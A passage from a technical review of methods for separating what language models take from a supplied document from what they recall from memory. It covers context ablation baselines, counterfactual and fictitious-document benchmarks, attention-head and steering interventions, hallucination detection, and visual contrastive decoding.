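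The no-context run measures what a model can recall without a document in the prompt. It can overstate how much memory contributes when a document is present. Fasolino's system is an extreme case, since it declined every question when it had only off-topic passages. Its instructions forbade answers from memory, however.

Relevant documents can also reduce how much a model says from memory. Tao and colleagues asked models to describe a topic, supplying between zero and 50 facts. The models wrote the most when given no facts, and adding just a few sharply reduced the number of statements that went beyond the context. Those few facts couldn't cover everything the models had said without them, so the models must have left out much that they could still have stated. The prompt also changed from "Tell me about" the topic to "With this information, tell me about" it, which could have encouraged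 the models to keep to the supplied facts.

### A document can cue a memory

A document supplied as context can also help a model recall an answer that the question alone did not elicit. So a model that fails without the document and succeeds with it did not necessarily read the answer there, although that is the usual conclusion.

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models to give two answers to each question, a "contextual" one from the supplied passage and a "parametric" one from memory. They paired questions from Natural Questions with the original passage, a passage with the answer replaced, a random passage or an empty one. The target parametric answer was always the original answer. The target contextual answer was whatever the passage supported, or "unanswerable" if the passage was random or empty.

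In one training example, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The altered passage begins "Brazil borders with seven countries" and lists Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus. The model should give "Brazil" as the contextual answer and "Ukraine" as the parametric one. The passage no longer names Ukraine, but its list of neighbours makes Ukraine easier to identify.

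If the parametric answers came only from the weights, they should have been equally accurate with every kind of context. The table gives their accuracy for the 11-billion-parameter model trained on all four kinds. The last column covers only questions whose answers had not appeared as answers in the training data.

| Context | All questions | Answers not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 7.4% |
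| Random passage | 30.2% | 7.1% |
| Passage with the answer replaced | 44.7% | 12.7% |
| Original passage | 74.9% | 68.1% |

The altered passages raised accuracy by 13.6 points over no context, even though they supported a different answer. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use hints in the rest of the passage. The score was much higher with the original passage because training had taught the model to give the same answer twice in that case.

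Even a small change to the passage could alter the "memorized" answer. When the model was asked for the man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* and the passage named Jonathan Cheban, its parametric answer was Scott Disick. When Aharoni and colleagues changed Cheban's name to Jason Momoa, who was never on the show, the parametric answer became Kanye West. Disick and West both appeared on the show, so the model seems to have drawn on memory each time, but the passage affected which name it recalled.

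Sometimes the model gave the same answer for both sources. After the researchers changed Sigmund Freud's name to Robert Remak in a passage about psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both the answer from the passage and the answer from memory. After they changed Johnny Depp to Ben Savage in a table about *Pirates of the Caribbean*, it gave Depp as both. Asking a model to label its sources therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

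The cueing effect may be this strong only in this model. Unusually, its training data included about 31,000 altered passages paired with the original answers, which rewarded it for inferring what the editors had removed. Most of the gain also came from answers it had seen in training. An ordinary model given the altered passage would probably answer "Brazil". To look for cueing in such a model, an experimenter could delete the answer from the passage, leave the rest, and check whether the model gives the original answer more often than it does without context.

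*DisentQA* also provides evidence that the closed-book score depends on how a model is trained after pretraining. The paper compares versions of the same T5 model that were trained in different ways, testing each with an empty context. A version trained only to answer closed-book scored 27.7%, while the versions that gave two answers scored between 20.7% and 31.1%.

Some answers require both the document and the model's memory. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about the shape of the planet where "Z-man" was born, with a document stating that he was born on Earth. The model can get the planet from the document but has to recall its shape from memory. If the probability of "spherical" rises when the model gets the document, PMI attributes the whole rise to the document, although the document never mentions shape.

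Models often failed to combine a new fact in the prompt with one they had memorized. On biological questions that required both, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 59.9% of the time when the prompt contained only the new fact, but 8.1% of the time when it also contained the memorized one. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without the new fact but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the context and often responded that it lacked the necessary information.

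### When either source would have been enough

If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.98 both with and without a document, the answer has a PMI of zero with the document. The model may still have read the answer there, because removing the document changes nothing if the model's memory is enough to produce the same answer. The same thing happens when two sentences state the same fact and only one is removed.

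Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when their documents repeated what the models already knew. Three models answered 93% to 99% of the simple questions correctly, but the team left these cases out of its main results, partly because it was hard to tell which source the models had used. Similarly, agreement cases in tests of decoding methods can show whether a method preserves a right answer, but not where the answer came from.

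Replacing the answer in the document with a false one makes the document disagree with what the model has memorized. If the model then gives the false answer, the document can determine the output. That makes it more plausible that the model also copied the answer from the original document, but doesn't prove it. The original document agreed with the model's memory, so the model might have used both. The model might also process a document differently when the document contradicts something it has memorized.

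A complete comparison would remove the document, then the model's memory, then both. Removing the document is easy, but an experimenter can't delete one fact from a model's weights by changing the prompt. The nearest substitute is to ask the same kind of question about invented people and places.

### The same questions about invented people and places

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, made this comparison with 100 documents, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects. Each document has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200. They made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its people, places, organizations, dates and numbers, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions. The replacements didn't change the structure of the text or the steps needed to answer the questions.

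Each document has rules that the new values must satisfy, because random replacements would have produced nonsense. If an original text has 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names, and 15 people checked its work, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

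The questions require the model to find a stated fact, do a calculation, reason about dates or draw some other inference. For each type, one question has an answer that changes with the names and numbers, one has an answer that stays the same, and one can't be answered from the document. For example, the model must use a country's fictitious history to work out how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length correctly answered 11, while another version of the same size answered 9.

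Tighidet and colleagues told nine models to use only the document. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the real to the fictitious documents on questions that required reasoning. The last column shows how often a wrong answer to a question about a fictitious document was the right answer to the original question.

| Model | Answer changed | Answer unchanged | Original answer among failures |
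|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5 | −4.2 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | 2.0% |

All nine drops in the first column are statistically significant. The largest drop for a single question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse. These were different questions, so the smaller drops may reflect the content of the questions and not just the unchanged answers. Results for unanswerable questions were mixed.

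When models failed on the fictitious versions, they almost never gave the original answers, which they would have done often if they had simply recalled them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 of the 3,000 fictitious reasoning questions whose answers had been changed. Its drop of 7.8 points corresponds to about 234 extra failures, but only six or seven of the 325 wrong answers matched the original answer.

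The invented names may have removed the cues for recalling the original answers, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models with the real names, changing only the numbers and dates. Even then, the models gave the original answer in only 2.0% to 3.2% of their failures.

So memory can help a model answer from a document without supplying the final answer. Someone who knows the Apollo programme will find a text about its missions easier to follow, even if the question asks for a calculation they have never done. Similarly, a model may be better at telling familiar people apart or connecting two mentions of the same event. *MemoReason* doesn't identify which of these, if any, caused the drops.

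The low rate of original answers shows that memory does not often override the document, but memory may still help the model answer the real questions. For example, a model that sometimes misreads a date might correct the error from memory when the document is real. When the document is fictitious, memory cannot correct the error, and the model gives a wrong answer that matches neither version. Memory would then have supplied part or all of some right answers to the real questions, even though the model rarely gave those answers to the fictitious ones.

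Unfamiliar wording could also be harder to process, whether or not the model has memorized any facts about the originals. If exposure to the real names were the main cause, documents with more common names might show larger drops. For OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training data are public, Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how common the names were and the size of the drop (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval including zero). The effects of replacing names and numbers also varied by model. On questions with unchanged answers, replacing only the names significantly lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score, while replacing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5 35B's.

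Most models scored slightly lower when documents mixed real and invented details than when all the details were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% overall on the real documents, 91.9% when 80% of the details were fictitious, and 92.3% when all of them were. Five of the six other models tested this way also scored slightly higher at 100% than at 80%. These increases were all less than one point and could be chance, but partly altered documents may be harder because they contradict what the model knows about the real names that remain.

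A run without context would not measure how much familiarity with a subject helps a model answer questions from a document about it. A model might be unable to answer any of these questions without the document, which would suggest that memory contributes nothing, and still answer more of them correctly when the document covers a familiar subject than when it covers an unfamiliar one. The gain from adding the document would include that benefit.

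### No-context scores on benchmarks

Designers of long-document benchmarks often publish the scores models get without the document, to check that models have to read it to answer. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) did this in *LongBench v2* for 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The table shows the percentage of right answers for two of the models they tested.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o, without → with | GLM-4 9B, without → with |
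|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 40.0 → 48.6 | 30.9 → 30.9 |
| Several documents | 125 | 25.6 → 44.0 | 21.6 → 27.2 |
| Learning from a long prompt | 81 | 32.1 → 58.0 | 18.5 → 33.3 |
| Long dialogues | 39 | 38.5 → 46.2 | 30.8 → 38.5 |
| Code repositories | 50 | 34.0 → 56.0 | 34.0 → 28.0 |
| Tables and other structured data | 33 | 18.2 → 51.5 | 21.2 → 24.2 |
| All | 503 | 33.1 → 50.1 | 26.2 → 30.2 |

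Without context, most models scored between 25% and 30%, which Bai and colleagues consider comparable to random guessing. They suggest that models scored higher on single documents and code because some of the material was in their training data. GPT-4o's 40.0% on single documents is well above the 25% expected from guessing, with a standard error of about 3.7 points. But its 34.0% on code comes from only 50 questions, so the standard error is about 6.7 points, and the score is only 9 points above 25%.

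Random guessing isn't the only useful baseline. About 30% of the benchmark's right answers are option C, so a model that always chose C would score about 30%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the others with a success rate of g, its score s is

s = k + g(1 − k), so k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

GPT-4o's overall score of 33.1% implies that it could answer about 11% of the questions without guessing if g is 25%, but only about 4% if g is 30%. Even these estimates are too simple, because a model can rule out an implausible option without being able to identify the right answer, and general knowledge can favour one option even if the model was not trained on the document. A high no-context score shows that a model can do well without reading the document, but not whether the benchmark has leaked into its training data.

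Open questions are harder to guess, but a model can sometimes still guess correctly. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports an average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it on questions about single documents. Without the document, the model could still give 2030 as the target year for a malaria goal, which is a public fact. But it answered "many" where the document described two obstacles, educational and financial. People can judge which of these answers is common knowledge, but the average alone can't separate questions answerable from common knowledge from those that need the document.

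A score with context can be misleading without the no-context score for comparison. In *Memorilla* (2026), a Qwen3 8B model scored 25.6% on a benchmark for personalized answers without any documents, and within about three points of that with all of them. Someone who saw only the full-context score might think the model had found a quarter of the answers in the documents. The scoring also matches each reply to the nearest of several set answers, so even a vague reply has some chance of being marked correct.

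Some designers try to remove guessable questions in advance. *RECON* (2026) had three models attempt 1,604 questions about case files without seeing the files, then dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. The models were instructed to abstain unless they were confident, and abstentions counted as failures to answer, so the filter may have kept questions that a model could guess if forced to. A newer model might also know answers that all three lacked.

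Another approach is to write material that could not have been in any model's training data. CL-Bench uses invented legal systems and programming languages, altered facts, and very specialized or recent knowledge. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of CL-Bench tasks without the context, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for a high score. General knowledge could still help, since a model trained on many real programming languages will learn an invented one more easily.

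*LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussions, checks several explanations for the models' scores separately. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 43.9% on the full benchmark and 35.4% on a subset where the models saw only the title or opening post. The paper concludes that knowing the topic isn't enough, but accuracy without any replies was still about four-fifths of accuracy on the full benchmark. The two scores come from different sets of questions, however. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, but the ranking of the models didn't change.

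*LongSocialBench* also checks for memorized sources by comparing model results on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018, which were probably in the training data, with results on Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Models did not do systematically better on the older discussions. This is some evidence against a large memorization effect, but the two sites host different kinds of discussion, and a difference in difficulty could have hidden a smaller effect.

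### Choosing a control

The best comparison depends on which explanation the experimenter wants to rule out. The instructions should stay the same across runs where possible. If one run replaces the document with irrelevant text, that text should be the same length as the document, so that the comparison doesn't also measure the effect of prompt length.

| Control | Compare with | What the difference identifies | What can still mislead |
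|---|---|---|---|
| No context | The full document | The total effect of supplying the document under that prompt | The document may have cued a memory, and there may be no difference if either source was enough |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | No context | The effect of having any document in the prompt, including suppressed recall | The effect depends on the instructions and on how closely the text resembles a useful source |
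| Irrelevant text of equal length | The full document | The effect of the document's relevant content | That content may still work by cueing a memory |
| Substituted answer | The full document | Which source the answer follows when the two conflict | The model may behave differently when they agree, and the edited text may be incoherent |
| Substituted answer | No context | Cued recall, if the original answer becomes more common | The editor may have left traces of the original answer |
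| Fictitious entities throughout | The original document | How much familiar content helps the model answer | Invented names may be harder to process for other reasons |
| Several prompts without context | One another | How far the apparent memory depends on wording | More attempts also give more chances for a lucky guess |

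## Do the model's internal mechanisms agree with the comparison of outputs?

When a model answers "Paris" both with and without a document, comparing the outputs can't show whether the answer it gave with the document came from the document or from memory. To find out, researchers measure the model's internal activity and change parts of it during a run to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing a run from inside

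A language model represents each token in its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward layers store much of the model's factual knowledge. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

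The logit lens applies this final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, which roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to 31 models and found that the memorized capital and the false one from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects the model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. A simpler test, called knocking out, sets the output of an attention head or layer to zero.

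### Heads that recall and heads that copy

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts that stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B, the study calculated how much the head's output directly raised the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "London". Some heads consistently favoured the memorized capital, and others favoured the one in the prompt.

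Multiplying the output of the single strongest memory head by −0.7 cut the share of memorized answers from 43% to 4% and raised the share of answers from the prompt from 26% to 86%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%.

Before the change, the model kept the memorized capital more often for countries that were common in its training data. Afterwards, a country's frequency made almost no difference, as expected if the intervention had removed the influence of memory. But a factor of −0.7 reverses the head's effect, whereas a factor of zero would only remove it. The reversed head lowers the scores of answers it used to support, much as CAD penalizes answers that the no-context run favours.

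"Memory head" may also be too broad a name. The tokens this head promoted most strongly were largely geographical. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, the model gave fewer answers from either memory or the prompt and more invalid ones. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similarly specialized head, whose weights alone could map some countries' names to their capitals. Another head in the same model was active in many tasks, including some that depended only on the prompt.

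Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the answer reaches the last token. They took questions that GPT-2 XL could answer from memory, added a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome", and blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model gave the memorized capital, blocking attention to "Rome" made that capital more probable, as expected. But blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The model apparently used that mention of France to recall the true capital. Running the model without context removes both this cue and the false answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false answer.

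To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues replaced part of the prompt with a meaningless token, patched one head at a time from that run into the original run, and measured the effect on the two answers. Averaged over eight models, removing the heads that most favoured the context raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing those that most favoured memorized knowledge raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

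They also compared this method with CAD. The false context about a capital was either one sentence or a short document, and the table shows the percentage of answers that followed it.

| Model | False context | Ordinary decoding | CAD | Heads knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Sentence | 40.8 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Document | 52.8 | 63.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-J | Sentence | 62.5 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
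| GPT-J | Document | 56.9 | 68.2 | 98.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sentence | 53.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Document | 4.0 | 70.6 | 73.4 |

Knocking out attention heads worked better than CAD in every row, but for Llama 2 the difference was at most three points, so the output probabilities alone contained nearly all the information needed to change the answer. For GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with a document, knocking out heads changed many answers that CAD could not.

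### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads do not always keep to one role, either recalling facts or copying them from the context. This makes it harder to tell which source a model is using by checking which heads are active. They built ParaConflict, a set of factual questions about capitals, authors, companies and other subjects. Each question comes with no false context, one false sentence or a fluent false paragraph.

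With a one-sentence context, researchers identified the four attention heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital. They then removed the same heads when the context was a paragraph.

| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in probability of the false answer, one sentence | Same change, fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
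| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads favoured memory when the context was a sentence but favoured the context when it was a paragraph. Li, Chen and Tong call all four "context heads", although by the usual definition a head is a memory head if removing it helps the context. The change in the conflict, which Fouilhé and colleagues describe as slight, had a large effect on the answers. Across the six subjects, Gemma gave the memorized answer 11.3% of the time after a false sentence and 0.2% of the time after a false paragraph.

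The effect of removing several heads together was also not the sum of their individual effects. With the false paragraph, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads work on vectors that earlier heads have changed, so removing an early head can alter what a later one does.

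Li, Chen and Tong reduced this problem by running the model twice. In the first run, they recorded the outputs of a few heads that had helped in every kind of conflict. In the second, they added scaled copies of those outputs. They chose the heads using only four examples, all about capitals. The share of memorized answers after a false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over all six subjects. Without a false paragraph, the model answered 78.1% of the questions correctly.

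In this experiment, the closed-book score was a good guide to what the model could still recall with a false paragraph in its prompt. The paragraph suppressed the memorized answers, but the information needed to produce them was still there. The 0.2% rate measured which answer the model gave, and would be badly misleading as a measure of what it could recall.

The same method can also favour the context. The table compares it with CAD on NQ-Swap and on MemoTrap's unfinished proverbs.

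| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | CAD | Two runs with scaled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | NQ-Swap | 38.7 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap | 24.5 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap | 18.5 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2B | Proverbs | 26.5 | 37.1 | 74.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Proverbs | 26.6 | 28.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Proverbs | 24.5 | 33.1 | 75.4 |

CAD nearly matched the internal method in two of the three NQ-Swap tests but fell far behind on proverbs. The difference may arise because CAD can only amplify shifts already present in the output probabilities, whereas changing the heads can create new ones. The internal method's advantage may not hold for other models and tasks. Augenstein reports that a broad comparison of techniques for controlling context use, including internal interventions, found no clear winner.

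### Is there a single switch?

Whether a model answers from memory or from context might be determined more simply than the behaviour of individual heads suggests. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction in a model's internal vectors that controls this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of prompts with the same false context and question. One prompt in each pair included an instruction to ignore the context, and the other included an instruction to use only the context.

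Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from one prompt into the other was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context became probable only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to determine which source to use and the later ones to supply the answer. Minder and colleagues then kept the model's weights fixed and trained a unit vector u at layer 16 so that swapping only the part of the layer's activation along u between the two prompts would swap their answers.

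With this direction, they could control the model without any instruction about which source to use. If h is the last token's vector, they replaced it with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u.

The first two terms remove the part of h that lies along u, and the last term sets that part to a chosen value c. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made the model answer from memory. A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. The trained model scored 83% with this intervention, compared with 95% when it had written instructions instead.

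The direction also worked in related models. In the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no training on the task, it scored 73% and clearly beat written instructions. In the base model, which has no instruction training, it scored 0% without examples but worked very well when the prompt included ten. It was relatively ineffective in a version of the base model trained separately on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but had to search for each family's direction separately.

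In these tests, changing one number was enough to switch a model between two sources, but this doesn't show that a model's reliance on context is a single quantity. Minder and colleagues looked only for a one-dimensional switch, and trained it on prompts that required the model to use one source or the other. Many questions need both, such as the one about the shape of the planet where a person was born. The models also did worse when the context changed only a step in a calculation ("5+1 = 8") than when it changed the final result ("(5+1)/2 = 7"). In the first case, the model has to do the division itself.

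A direction that can control a model may still play little part in its normal behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* by changing how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt stated "The grass is definitely purple", and another called the same claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the first kind of prompt 90% of the time and the second kind 14% of the time.

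The researchers found an "authority" direction by comparing confident and doubtful prompts whose context agreed with the model's memory. Adding a large amount of this direction to the model's internal vectors on doubtful prompts with false context raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%. To keep the change within naturally occurring values, they then swapped the vectors' components along this direction between matching confident and doubtful prompts at eight layers.

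Shih and colleagues report that these exchanges reproduced 68% of the original difference in Qwen2.5, 56% in Llama 3.1 and 30% in OLMo 2, while random directions had almost no effect. These percentages add the effects of both halves of the exchange, so a perfect exchange would score 200%. On average, each half reproduced about 34%, 28% and 15% of the difference. The direction affects the model's normal choice but accounts for less than half of the effect of wording.

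Adding three more directions raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on new questions from 33% to 84%. However, directions built with the "confident" and "doubtful" labels shuffled often did just as well, so the extra effect wasn't specific to authority.

The directions also depended on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions scored 9% on the same 200-point scale, while one learned from materials questions scored 57%. In another test, a direction learned from questions about states distinguished confident from doubtful prompts about countries almost perfectly, but moving the model's vector along it at any single layer had almost no effect on the answers. An experimenter can therefore read information from a model's vectors that the model doesn't use, in that form, to choose an answer.

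### Detecting answers that the document does not support

Internal measurements can also help find mistakes. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to detect answers that contradict or go beyond a correct document. Their method computes two scores from a single run with the document:

- **The external context score** takes the document tokens that an attention head attends to most and measures how similar their final vectors are to that of the token the model is writing.
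- **The parametric knowledge score** applies the logit lens before and after a feed-forward layer and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. A high score means that the layer changed the prediction a lot.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for supported answers than for unsupported ones. Unsupported answers had higher parametric scores, especially in the later layers. ReDeEP selects the most informative heads and layers, then subtracts a weighted sum of the context scores from a weighted sum of the parametric scores.

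Sun and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random unsupported answer gets a higher score than a random supported one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On RAGTruth, a hand-labelled dataset, the better version of ReDeEP scored between 0.75 and 0.82 for three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best alternative for each. For Llama 2 7B, that alternative was RAGAS, which checks the answer against the document without needing access to the model's internals. RAGAS scored 0.729 and ReDeEP 0.746. On a second dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP's lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.03 to 0.12.

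These results show that the scores help predict whether the document supports an answer, but they don't show where the answer came from. A remembered answer can closely resemble the document, and a feed-forward layer can change a prediction by processing what the attention heads have just read. Sun and colleagues call the scores proxies. They also found that the parametric score was lower when the model knew the right answer than when it didn't and gave an unsupported one, so the score can't be a simple measure of how much the model remembers.

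### When the context's effect fades before the output

A document can also affect the middle of the network more than the final output. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to measure how easily the document's answer could be predicted from each layer's vector. This measure, V-usable information, rises from one layer to the next when the average log-probability of that answer rises. In many models it rose through the middle layers, then levelled off or fell. In one example, the document's answer, "Google", had the highest probability at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

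The logit lens can be inaccurate in middle layers because later layers process their vectors further, so Yuan and colleagues also intervened by multiplying the vector at a selected layer by five. The table gives exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B on CounterFact, where the document's answer counts as correct. "Early exit" means taking the prediction directly from the best earlier layer.

| Method | All questions | Document differs from memory | Document agrees with memory |
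|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.3 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| CAD | 63.7 | 57.9 | 79.5 |
| Early exit | 70.8 | 66.5 | 86.9 |
| Amplified layer | 75.0 | 69.6 | 91.3 |
| Amplified layer and CAD | 75.7 | 71.4 | 88.7 |

Early exit beat CAD, so the later layers must have been weakening answers that were already available. A comparison of final outputs would have underestimated how much the document affected the model. Amplifying the layer also preserved correct answers when the document agreed with the model's memory, while CAD lost more than 11 points.

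Yuan and colleagues chose a layer without knowing the answers by using KL divergence to compare each layer's internal states with and without the document. Others compare outputs in the same way. The divergence closely tracked usable information across layers, so the two measures can agree about the document's influence in the middle of the network even when that influence has weakened by the end.

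### When both runs give the same answer

Internal evidence would be most useful when the document repeats what the model already knows, but *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing attribution methods fail when the two overlap.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared internal and output measures on the same passages. They ran nine models with and without a passage from Wikipedia and recorded how the generated text, output probabilities and internal vectors differed. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the passage was likely to have been in the model's training data.

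Using all the measures, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.836. Using only the internal vectors, it scored 0.833, so the output measures added almost nothing. Standard tests of how probable the model found the passage itself did little better than chance, at 0.572 on average for the best one. (A version that used the labels to choose which internal direction to measure scored up to 0.981, but the test included the 100 passages used to make that choice, so this figure is probably too high.)

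A model that has seen a passage in training doesn't necessarily use that memory when the passage is in its prompt, and Yu, Xing and colleagues state that their method can't certify the source of a single answer. The classifier may have detected differences between older and newer subjects rather than memory, because the passages from the training data dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic changed the results only slightly, but left the difference in dates. The signal also collapsed on MIMIR, another benchmark, and the researchers attribute this to confounding between domains.

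Interventions provide more direct evidence. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts containing one sentence with a country's true capital and another with a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it could answer all these questions without context, so comparing its answers would not have shown whether they came from the prompt or from memory. The researchers then blocked its attention to different parts of the prompt and found that it was copying the capital from the true sentence. When the prompt contained only a false sentence, the model had instead recalled the capital from the country's name.

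So an intervention can sometimes identify the source even when the answer stays the same. But this result is an average over simple prompts in one small, old model, and the prompts also contained a false sentence. To identify the source of an individual answer, a method would need to find both the copying route and the recall route and block each in turn. This is difficult because heads are unstable, and blocking one route may activate another that the model had not been using.

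Some answers may also have no single source. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, blocking copying or recall alone lowers it only to 0.97, and blocking both lowers it to 0.10. Either route was then enough to produce the answer.

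## Does the comparison work when part of the context is an image?

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. The picture is part of the context, while the model has memorized what pictures usually show, such as yellow bananas. A model that relies too much on this memorized knowledge may describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination.

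Removing the picture should expose these expectations, just as removing a document exposes memorized facts, but the results can vary greatly depending on how the picture is removed.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, applied the formula of context-aware decoding to pictures. Their second run keeps the question but mixes the picture v with random noise ε:

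v′ = √a · v + √(1 − a) · ε.

The picture is clean when a is 1 and pure noise when a is 0. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) then samples each token from softmax[(1 + α) z_clean − α z_noised], with α = 1 in the main experiments. It also applies the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding, again excluding tokens with less than a tenth of the highest probability, where the probabilities are computed with the clean picture.

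One of their pictures shows a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, "black" became less probable, and the usual colours, "yellow" and "green", overtook it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Answer | Clean picture | Noised picture | VCD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| "black" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "green" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All three colours pass the cut-off, which is 0.05 here.

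Leng and colleagues tested VCD on POPE, a set of 27,000 yes–no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half are about absent objects, chosen at random, because they are common ("popular"), or because they often appear alongside objects in the image ("adversarial"). VCD raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points across three models.

### Where the gains came from

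Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the improvement to two side effects. One comes from the cut-off. Leng and colleagues had compared VCD with ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks the less probable answer. In one example, a model asked about a cell phone gives "yes", the wrong answer, a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The cut-off excludes any answer below 9.1%, which leaves only "no", the same answer greedy decoding would pick.

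The other side effect is a general shift towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the random questions about photographs from COCO, a standard collection. With noised pictures it answered "yes" to 28.2%, probably because the noise hid the objects. Subtracting the noised run, which favours "no", pushes the result towards "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 with the clean picture and 0.20 with the noised one, VCD raises the probability to 0.73, whether or not the object is there.

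VCD makes "yes" answers more frequent, which improves accuracy if a model answers "no" too often but lowers it if the model answers "yes" too often. On the random COCO questions, VCD with greedy decoding raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, LLaVA already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

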